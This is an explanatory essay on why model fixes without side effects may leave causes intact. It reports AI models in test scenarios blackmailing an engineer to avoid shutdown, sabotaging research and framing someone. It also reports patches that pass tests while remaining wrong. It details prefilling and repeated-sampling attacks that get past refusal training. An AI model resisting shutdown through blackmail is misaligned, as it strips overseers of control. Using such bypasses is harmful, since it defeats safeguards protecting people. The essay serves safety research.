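# Why a fix with no visible side effects may still miss the underlying cause

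## What does a fix without side effects seem to show?

Developers often find that a new language model, a computer program that produces text, does something they never intended. It may flatter its users, make up sources, or help with requests it ought to refuse. Developers respond with a fix, a change meant to stop that particular misbehaviour (the target behaviour). The fix can be further training, a direct edit to the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), or an instruction placed before every conversation. Because changing one part of a model can disturb another, developers also check for side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the target, welcome or unwelcome.

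Suppose a chatbot abandons a correct answer whenever a user insists on a wrong one. Its developer writes a few thousand example conversations in which the chatbot politely sticks to the correct answer, then trains the model on them. Afterwards the chatbot no longer gives in, and its scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following are unchanged. The developer understandably concludes that the cause was small and is now gone, since removing a fault that ran all through the model would surely have changed other behaviour too.

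A fix without side effects seems to show that the underlying cause was narrow and that training removed it. The underlying cause is whatever in the model produces the target behaviour and would produce it again if the fix wore off or something bypassed it. If both claims are true, the developer has a precise fix. If training only stopped the behaviour in the places where it usually appears, the fix is shallow and the cause is still there.

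Something close to the plain case happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown when they faced fictional ethical dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious first remedy, which was to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test and train Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Across three test scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also had the assistant reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But results on automated audits that covered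 misconduct outside these scenarios had not improved.

Kutasov and colleagues took the lack of side effects as a warning, because they had other grounds for thinking the fault was large. Without those grounds, a reader could take it for the precise repair of a small fault. The safety training behind the Claude 4 models was almost entirely chat, with very little on situations where a model acts through software tools, and the researchers considered the blackmail test representative of a much wider failure. They therefore thought training on scenarios resembling the test was likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". They think direct training is sensible for a fault that really is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals).

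A developer cannot tell from the blackmail score which kind of fault they have dealt with. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter post with the same title, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, where Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 had trained on the look-alike scenarios and the later models had not, but their scores are the same. Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model trained on those scenarios, also reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

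### How developers train and correct a model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text for this prediction task alone. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way the text suggests, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Further training in how to behave turns it into an aligned model, which answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. Most of this later work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

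In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. Anthropic's blackmail remedy mostly used this method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

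DPO is worth a closer look because researchers have traced what it does inside a model. For a prompt *x*, a preferred continuation *y₊* and a rejected continuation *y₋*, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, π_θ is the model in training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Before training the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves the probability of the rejected one. With β at 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Every term in the formula concerns the probability of a finished piece of text.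 No term refers to whatever inside the model made the rejected text likely in the first place, so any internal change that shifts the probabilities by the same amount earns the same reduction in loss.

The frozen copy also keeps the new model close to the old one. Closeness is usually measured by KL divergence, which is a number for how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) over all outcomes. Suppose the next token can only be "tea" or "coffee". One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. (Swapping the models gives 0.51, because the measure is not symmetric.) If the second model gave 0.88 and 0.12 instead, the divergence would be only 0.002, and for identical predictions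 it is zero.

Averaging this number over a response can make two different models look practically the same. If they differ by 0.37 at a single position of a 100-token response and agree everywhere else, the average is below 0.004.

### Removing, redirecting and blocking a cause

Suppose a base model has picked up insulting language from its training text, and a developer trains it to be polite. The training may remove the cause, so that whatever produced the insults is gone from the weights and no later change brings them back more easily than in a model that never had them. It may instead redirect the inputs that used to set off the machinery that produces insults, leaving that machinery intact. Or it may block the cause's expression, so that the same inputs still set off the machinery but a later step keeps the insults out of the text. In a conversation, the model looks polite in all three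 cases. Redirecting and blocking are shallow fixes because they leave the underlying cause in place.

Redirecting is the best documented of the three. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) worked with GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards. They located vectors in its weights that push the output towards toxic words, then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen because they provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The checks for side effects found little change. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.34, and a score for overlap with real Wikipedia sentences went from 0.193 to 0.195.

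The toxic vectors were still in the model, practically unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 would mean that the two point in exactly the same direction). Many tiny shifts across the layers had added up to an offset, so the prompts activated the toxic vectors less strongly. Lee and colleagues describe the capability as "not removed, but rather bypassed", and showed that the toxic behaviour could return.

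Their account of the mechanism has since needed correction. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the exercise on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. They took each original model and set only the activations of its toxic neurons to the values they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement, depending on the model. The rest came from small changes spread over all the neurons in the network's feed-forward layers, roughly half of them pushing away from toxicity and half towards it, with a net reduction. The two groups still agree on the point that matters for the inference, which is that the weights that write toxic words into the output hardly move.

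The measurements by Yang and colleagues also show that whether a fix looks clean depends on the test. The Wikipedia overlap score changed by 0.004 or less in all four models, but for Llama-3.1-8B the logarithm of perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.69, which means that perplexity more than doubled. An investigator who ran only the overlap test would have reported no side effects for that model.

### The inference in numbers

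Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change our confidence in each hypothesis. We multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Here the evidence is that the target behaviour has stopped and the tests found no side effects. The three hypotheses start out equally probable, and the chances in the third column are invented for illustration.

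| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a clean result (invented) | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cause, removed | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Broad cause, removed | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Broad cause, only blocked | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Removing something small should disturb little else, so the probability of a clean result is 0.9. Removing something that many behaviours depend on should usually cause changes elsewhere, so the probability is 0.2. Blocking a broad cause only where it surfaces leaves everything else unchanged, so a clean result is again very likely.

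After the clean result, the probability that the fix removed a broad cause falls from 0.33 to 0.10. But the result does not help distinguish a narrow cause that was removed from a broad cause that was only blocked. These two hypotheses were equally probable before the result and remain so. If one had started three times as probable as the other, it would still be three times as probable. Only a test for which the two hypotheses imply different results can change their relative probability.

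In this example, the clean check raises the probability of the developer's actual conclusion, "narrow and gone", from 0.33 to 0.45. But it lowers the probability that the cause is gone, whatever its size, from 0.67 (the sum of the two "removed" rows) to 0.55. The overall probability falls because the hypothesis that lost the most probability was one in which the fix had worked.

The table omits the case where the cause is narrow and the fix only blocked it. That case would also give a clean result nearly every time, and adding it as a fourth hypothesis with an equal prior lowers the posterior of "narrow and gone" to 0.31. Redirecting doesn't need its own row because it also leaves the cause in place and would look just as clean as blocking.

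### Two premises

The developer's inference becomes much stronger if two further things are true, and people who draw it seldom state either.

One premise is that the side-effect tests cover the places where side effects would appear. The 0.2 in the table reflects this premise. If the tests miss those places, they will usually find no side effects even when the fix removes a broad cause. Raising the 0.2 to 0.8 gives posteriors of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.35, which are barely different from the priors, so the check provides almost no evidence.

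Checks for side effects can be quite limited. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. A method counted as harmless to general ability unless it lowered the model's score on one of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) or IFEval (obeying explicit instructions about the form of an answer). A drop counted only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the new score lay below that of the original model, so a modest drop could pass. So could a change in tone, in willingness to give medical information, or in how the model treats people it disagrees with, since none of the benchmarks measures these.

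The general-ability screen is a fair way to catch fixes that make a model less capable, which was its purpose. To test whether a fault was gone, Chen and colleagues instead used a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model there on all ten failures. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, instead of the usual three to five, the improvement did not generalise. The general-ability screen does not measure whether an improvement generalises. Still, some of these fixes plainly worked beyond the examples that produced them, so a fix without visible side effects is not necessarily shallow.

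The other premise, that nothing local can hold back a broad cause, is intuitive but hard to maintain as a general rule. One valve can cut off the water to a whole building while the mains stay full. A language model can be blocked in a similar way, because it produces all its output one token at a time, and a refusal at the start of a response usually settles how the rest of it goes. Safety training does seem to act mostly on the first few tokens of a response. If the premise held, the inference would be reasonable, since lowering the chance of a clean result under "broad cause, only blocked" from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the posterior of "narrow and gone" to 0.69.

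So the evidence that a fix is precise is largely the evidence for these two premises, and unchanged test scores support neither.

### The same inference in software

With a language model, it is hard to check afterwards whether the conclusion was right. This is much easier with ordinary software, where researchers have more than ten years of experience with the same mistake.

Automatic program repair tools take a faulty program and a suite of tests. The program fails at least one test and passes others, which check behaviour it should keep. The tool tries changes until every test passes. Such a patch is the software equivalent of a fix that removes the target behaviour with no visible side effects. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reserve the word "plausible" for a patch that passes a given test suite. A correct patch has to meet the program's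 requirements over its whole range of use, and any finite suite tests only part of that range.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how well automatically generated patches did on tests that the repair tools had not seen. The study used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool that analyses a reference solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, were given only the instructor's tests and accepted only patches that passed all of them. The median patch passed 75% of the unseen tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break unseen behaviour than to repair it. Trimming patches to their smallest form did not help, so a small patch is not necessarily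 a precise one. The students also overfitted to the tests when they repaired their own programs, and the tools did about as well as they did. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger software.

Results were worse on larger software. Earlier papers had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, along with the output of two related tools, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave correct output even on the original test inputs. The errors had gone unnoticed partly because some tests checked only that the program finished without an error code. GenProg had plausible patches for the other 18 defects, but correct patches for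 only 2 of them. AE had correct patches for 3 of the 27 defects it had plausibly patched, and RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair) for 2 of 10.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. They removed a line or block, or added an early exit that kept the faulty code from running. This stopped the misbehavior but had serious side effects, including new security holes and the loss of features that people wanted. The patches passed because the test suites barely tested the code in question. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it matched or beat the other three tools on both plausible and correct patches. When they corrected the test scripts, added the missing tests, and reran GenProg on the cases where its patches had been wrong, it found no patches.

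AI coding agents are much better than those crude tools, but the gap has only narrowed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, but 2,184 of them, about one in five, failed the stronger tests. In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, the program had to hand a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password passed it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed edge cases. A second Django example, in *Probe to Generate* (2026), is even closer to treating a symptom. The tests for one issue check the output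 of the function that needed changing, but not the web-address processing that depends on it, so a patch can correct the first and neglect the second.

Stronger tests also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the reference solution and so could reject a valid alternative. They corrected these tests before calculating the figure of one in five. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or about 15%.

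These counts show that passing all the tests means little unless we know how the patch was produced. Of the defects for which GenProg found a plausible patch, it correctly fixed about one in nine. For recent coding agents, perhaps four in five plausible patches are correct. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ and one figure counts defects while the other counts patches, but the gap is large. Part of it comes from the number of wrong patches available. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined two later repair tools and found that, among the changes they could reach, plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A search that stops at the first passing patch will therefore usually stop at a wrong one. In Bayesian terms, the abundance of wrong patches affects the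 priors, which the example above set equal for convenience. Whether training a language model is more like GenProg's search or a competent programmer's depends on the training process, and we can't determine it from unchanged benchmark scores.

A fix to a language model is harder to check than a fix to ordinary code. A programmer who doubts a patch can read the code, see that a password might be a number, and write the missing test. Researchers can interpret only fragments of a language model's weights, such as the toxic vectors in GPT-2, and even there the first explanation of what the fix had done accounted for less than a quarter of its effect.

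## How far into a response does safety training reach?

On ordinary tests, training a model to refuse harmful requests works very well. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, 68.6% of the responses were harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned model that Meta built from it, gave no harmful responses at all. The researchers then compared aligned and base models token by token and found that they differ mainly over the first few tokens of a response. They named this shallow safety alignment. Their paper came out in June 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. (Its first author is not the Qi who re-examined GenProg's patches.)

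### Refusal openings, divergence and prefilling

The study used the base and aligned versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The weights of all four are public, so outsiders can compare them directly. The 330 requests came from HEx-PHI, a test set that covers 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that drew a harmful response. Papers call it the attack success rate when someone is trying to get around the refusals.

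Aligned models begin their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues therefore gave these stock openings to the base models. They used prefilling, which places some tokens at the start of the response so that the model continues as if it had produced them itself. Prefilling "I apologize" cut base Llama-2's harmful-response rate from 68.6% to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. The same openings cut base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. The aligned Gemma's rate was 2.1% without prefilling, so on this test the five-word opening made the base model at least as safe as Google's safety training did.

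People who begin by declining usually go on declining, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Training could therefore get nearly the whole benefit just by making a refusal opening more probable. But the experiment shows only that this shortcut exists. To find out whether the aligned models had taken it, the researchers had to look at what training had changed at each position in the response.

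They did this with KL divergence, measured one token at a time. First they obtained a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave the aligned model and the base model the same request *x* and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token *k*:

$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

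Here *y* with the subscript "<*k*" stands for the part of the harmful answer already written. In both pairs, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Predictions may converge with length partly for reasons unrelated to safety, because longer text constrains what comes next for any model. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found the same fading on material that had nothing to do with harmful requests. But a model with deep safety training should keep diverging on harmful text, because at every position it should give some probability to breaking off. The measure can detect this, since divergence at later tokens rose when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to abandon harmful answers partway through.

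The objection doesn't apply to the last measurement, which is of behaviour. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first *k* tokens of the harmful answers and let it continue.

| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the rise in harmful responses comes within the first five tokens of the supplied opening, and the rate hardly changes beyond twenty. It stays somewhat below the base model's 68.6%, so the two models still differ, though the comparison is loose because the base model had no opening to continue. A few steps of further training on harmful examples also undo the refusals, with the largest changes again in the first tokens.

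### The arithmetic

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a harmful answer *h* to a request *x*,

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token. The second is the probability of all the rest, given that first token.

Suppose that a base model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, having produced it, completes the answer with probability 0.95. The probability of a full harmful answer is then 0.665. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second alone, the probability of a full harmful answer falls to 0.0095. A tester who sends 330 such requests should expect about 219 harmful answers before the training and about 3 after it. But the training has not changed the model's behavior from the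 second token on, so anyone who supplies the first token will still get the harmful answer 95% of the time.

A different kind of training would produce the same test result. It might leave the model as likely as before to start a harmful answer, but make it stop partway through almost every time.

| | Starts a harmful answer | Finishes it once started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
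| Shallow fix | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Fix to the later tokens | 0.7 | 0.0136 | 0.0095 |

The usual test measures only the last column. When the first token is already in place, the model with one fix goes on to give a harmful answer 95% of the time, and the model with the other fix does so 1.4% of the time.

The KL measurement also distinguishes them. If we treat the first token as a choice between starting a harmful answer and starting a refusal, the shallow fix produces a divergence of about 1.14 at the first position and exactly zero at every later position of the harmful answer. As with the tea and coffee, averaging over the whole answer would hide the difference.

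A small first factor also gives little protection when somebody can ask many times. If each attempt has a 0.0095 chance of producing a harmful answer, fifty independent attempts at one request have a 38% chance of producing at least one. Qi and colleagues saw something like this when they varied the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 54.9% of the requests, even though the researchers hadn't supplied the opening of its answers.

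### Why ordinary tests find nothing wrong

A safety test sends a harmful request and lets the model answer from the beginning. A shallow fix has its effect at the beginning of the response, so the fix looks complete. Qi and colleagues write that this type of alignment "can appear safe in pre-deployment testing".

Tests for side effects use harmless requests. The model was unlikely to begin its answers to such requests with a refusal before the training and should still be unlikely to afterwards, so it answers questions about history or algebra as it did before. The training has also not changed what the model does in the middle of a text, where it does most of the work on a benchmark question.

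Tests can also miss side effects because of their format. Safety training for chat models uses markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, but many benchmarks of general ability leave the markers out and present each question as plain text to complete. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that such tests bypass the part of safety training that is tied to the chat format. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an instruction to weigh up each request before replying. Its scores on six benchmarks were identical to two decimal places with and without the instruction, because the plain-text format omits it. After the researchers also trained the model for safety, the average of the six went from 66.3 to 66.8. But in chat format, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on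 a similar test.

### Replications on other models

The pattern has also turned up in many models newer than Llama-2 and Gemma-7B. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested chat models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. When the researchers sent the harmful requests in AdvBench, another widely used set, on their own, the models refused nearly all of them. When 25 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the refusal rate fell below 10%. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests and 1.3% of those in HEx-PHI.

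These figures count refusals, and a response that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so a vague, useless answer would count as a failure. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, prefilled the responses of nine open models with six tokens, then scored the results with both a keyword search and a model trained to judge harmfulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search put the harmful-response rate at 73.1% and the trained model put it at 22.9%. For Llama-2-7B, the two methods nearly agreed, at 29.8% and 27.1%. Safety training may therefore reach further into the newer Llama's responses than keyword counts suggest, though 22.9% is still far above the model's rate when it answers from the beginning.

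Xue and colleagues also compared two closely related models with 13 billion weights, one with safety training and one without. The safety training gave no protection when openings of various lengths were in place.

The size of the effect differs widely between models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested four open chat models on harmful requests, both alone and with the opening of a harmful answer already supplied. They repeated both tests after giving each model an extra round of conventional refusal training.

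| Model | Ordinary requests | Opening supplied | Ordinary, after extra training | Opening supplied, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Gemma-7B holds up fairly well and Llama-3-8B hardly at all, although their scores on ordinary requests are close. Those scores would not have predicted the difference.

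The last two columns matter most for a developer who has just applied a fix. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B answered more than a third of harmful requests. Afterwards it answered none. Its score fell only from 59.0 to 57.5 on MMLU and from 41.7 to 41.3 on school mathematics, though its score for conversational quality fell from 6.55 to 5.33 out of 10. By the usual standards the fault was gone, but with a supplied opening the model still gave harmful answers 91% of the time. In Llama-2-7B, the rate of harmful answers without a supplied opening fell from 0.2% to zero after the extra training, while the rate with one more than doubled. Another version of Mistral, whose training examples included refusals partway through a harmful answer, also gave no harmful answers without a supplied opening, so ordinary tests would rate the two versions as equally safe. With a supplied opening, it gave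 harmful answers only 0.6% of the time.

Training drifts towards the shallow version partly because a refusal or a harmful answer becomes much easier to predict once it has begun. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this increase in predictability in two base models.

### How much of alignment is restyling?

If most of a model's safety depends on the first few words of its response, the rest of alignment may also be a matter of style. Some researchers have hypothesized that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on text, and that alignment mostly changes the style of its output. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this is true in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*.

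A language model uses many layers of computation to turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a single final layer to turn that list into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers froze all the earlier layers of base Llama-2 and trained only a correction to the final one, so that the output came as close as possible to that of the aligned Llama-2 chat model. The correction can make some tokens more likely and others less likely, but it can't change how the model relates the tokens in the text to one another, because that happens in the frozen layers.

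The 7-billion-weight base model gave harmful answers to 66% of AdvBench requests, while the chat model and the restyled base model gave none. In mathematics, the base model solved 3.7% of the problems, the restyled model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. Across two sizes of Llama-2, restyling recovered on average 58% of the chat models' gain over the base models in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. The divergence between the restyled model and the chat model was close to zero for about the first ten tokens and larger after that.

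One of their examples shows that restyling can improve an answer's layout without correcting its arithmetic. When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model gave a jumbled sum and a wrong answer. The restyled model set out the three subtotals neatly, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

So alignment as a whole is more than style, and safety looks like its most superficial part, though the second conclusion needs some care. Chen and colleagues measured safety with ordinary requests, and a response can pass that kind of test just by opening with a refusal. Their result shows that changing the final layer can produce a perfect score on such a test. It doesn't show that Meta's safety training made only the same kind of change, because the 0.0% would be the same if that training had gone much deeper.

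*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) supports the idea that what survives of the base model is mostly a way of writing. It examined the tokens that the base model still favours more than the aligned model does. These were mainly formatting, punctuation and other structural tokens, and few were explicitly harmful. There were more of them when the models were processing harmful material than in harmless conversation. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a model can finish a harmful answer just by continuing the text that is already there.

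*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, describes the evidence from this line of work as compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings. It adds that the studies do not establish that this later training affects only style.

### Training that reaches further

The pattern isn't a law of nature, and training can spread its effect over more of the response. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to begin every reply with a short written assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and only then the answer. The researchers compared each trained model with the same model under the same instructions but without the training. The divergence was not concentrated in the first few tokens. It was spread over the written assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded as the answer went on. (This isn't quite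 the comparison that Qi and colleagues made, because the starting models here had already been through safety training.)

The protection extended past the decision, but unevenly. When the researchers overwrote the decision with "comply", the untrained models' safety collapsed, while the trained models stayed far safer. The researchers also fixed the decision at "refuse", placed part of a harmful answer after it, and let the models continue. A few tokens of the harmful answer undid most of the untrained models' safety. All the models eventually gave way, though the trained Llama resisted well at first and weakened gradually. The trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than its untrained version.

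*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a more even result for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On safety data, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it was very low. This makes it hard to infer depth from side effects, because a fix that reached far into the response left ordinary behaviour almost as untouched as a shallow fix would. High divergence shows that training changed the predictions throughout the response, but finding out whether that change would stop a harmful answer takes a test that supplies the response's opening.

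Some evidence also suggests that models carry a usable safety signal much deeper into a response than their refusals indicate. Zhang and colleagues inserted, partway through harmful answers, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Models with good safety training then often broke off and refused. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations at the inserted marker told harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, at depths of up to 500 tokens. Safety training seems to have tied refusal to the start of the model's turn, so repeating the marker brings the refusal back. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the signal comes from safety training, because models may have learned to recognise harmful text during their first training on ordinary text.

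### What is unknown about closed models

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models, most of them small. Outsiders can't calculate the per-token divergence for closed models, which companies offer only as a service. The calculation needs the full next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and the base model, and the companies don't provide access to the base model.

Researchers can supply the opening of a response only where the service allows it. Zhang and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025. They describe it as strongly aligned at depth, yet it refused fewer than 25% of requests once 100 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. When they inserted the marker for the model's turn, refusals went back above 95%, even after 500 tokens. The low refusal rate suggests that a leading company's safety training had the same weakness,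 perhaps starting further into the response. But it is one rate for one model, with refusals identified by keywords, and it does not measure how Claude's successors or other companies' models behave.

Even a good result would be hard to interpret from outside. A service may run a separate filter over the output, so a tester who sees a harmful answer stop after 30 tokens can't tell whether the model's own training or the filter stopped it. If it was the training, the fix goes deeper than the opening, but if it was the filter, the model's safety training may be as shallow as Llama-2-7B-Chat's.

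## Why does training settle on a shallow fix?

Safety training sometimes changes little beyond the opening of a response. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) attributes this to the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than to poor data or too little training. If the first few words of an answer determine whether it will be harmful, the best solution to the objective changes only those words. More training on the same objective would then never deepen the fix.

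### What the objective rewards

Young writes the objective of standard safety training as

$$H(\theta) = \lambda \cdot E[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{base})$$

Here *y* is a complete response and Harm(*y*) is its harm score, between 0 and 1. E is the average over responses from P_θ, the model being trained. λ sets how much harm counts, and the last term is the KL divergence from the base model. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the sum as small as possible.

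The score belongs to the whole response, so training has to divide the credit among the tokens. Young does this by following the expected harm as a response unfolds. Let *h_t* be the average harm of all the ways in which the model might finish the response after its first *t* tokens. Before the first token, *h₀* is the model's overall rate of harm. After the last token, it is the actual score. Each token moves the figure up or down, and at each step the possible moves average to zero. The harm information at position *t* is the average squared size of the move:

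$$I_t = E\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

It is the average variance in expected harm due to token *t*. The values for all positions add up to the total variance of harm.

Young then works out how much each position contributes to the gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the weights. The contribution of position *t* to the harm term is

$$G_t = E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

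The second quantity in the covariance is the change in weights that would make token *y_t* more probable. Training therefore makes a token less likely when it leads to more harm than its alternatives. If every next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

If the first *k* tokens of a response always determine its harm score, every later position contributes exactly zero, however long training lasts. Young calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon. When λ is small, the KL divergence from the base model at position *t* after training is of order λ²·I_t, so training barely changes positions with almost no harm information.

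### A response of two tokens

Suppose a model's responses have only two tokens, and the first determines whether the response is harmful, which happens with probability 0.3. The expected harm starts at 0.3. After the first token, it rises to 1 with probability 0.3 or falls to 0 with probability 0.7, so I₁ = 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The second token doesn't change the expected harm, so I₂ = 0.

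Another model has two equally likely first tokens, one leading to harm with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Expected harm starts at 0.5 and moves by 0.3 either way, so I₁ = 0.3² = 0.09. After the worse first token, the second token raises expected harm from 0.8 to 1 with probability 0.8 or lowers it to 0 with probability 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The better first token also gives 0.16, so I₂ = 0.16. Then I₁ + I₂ = 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with even odds.

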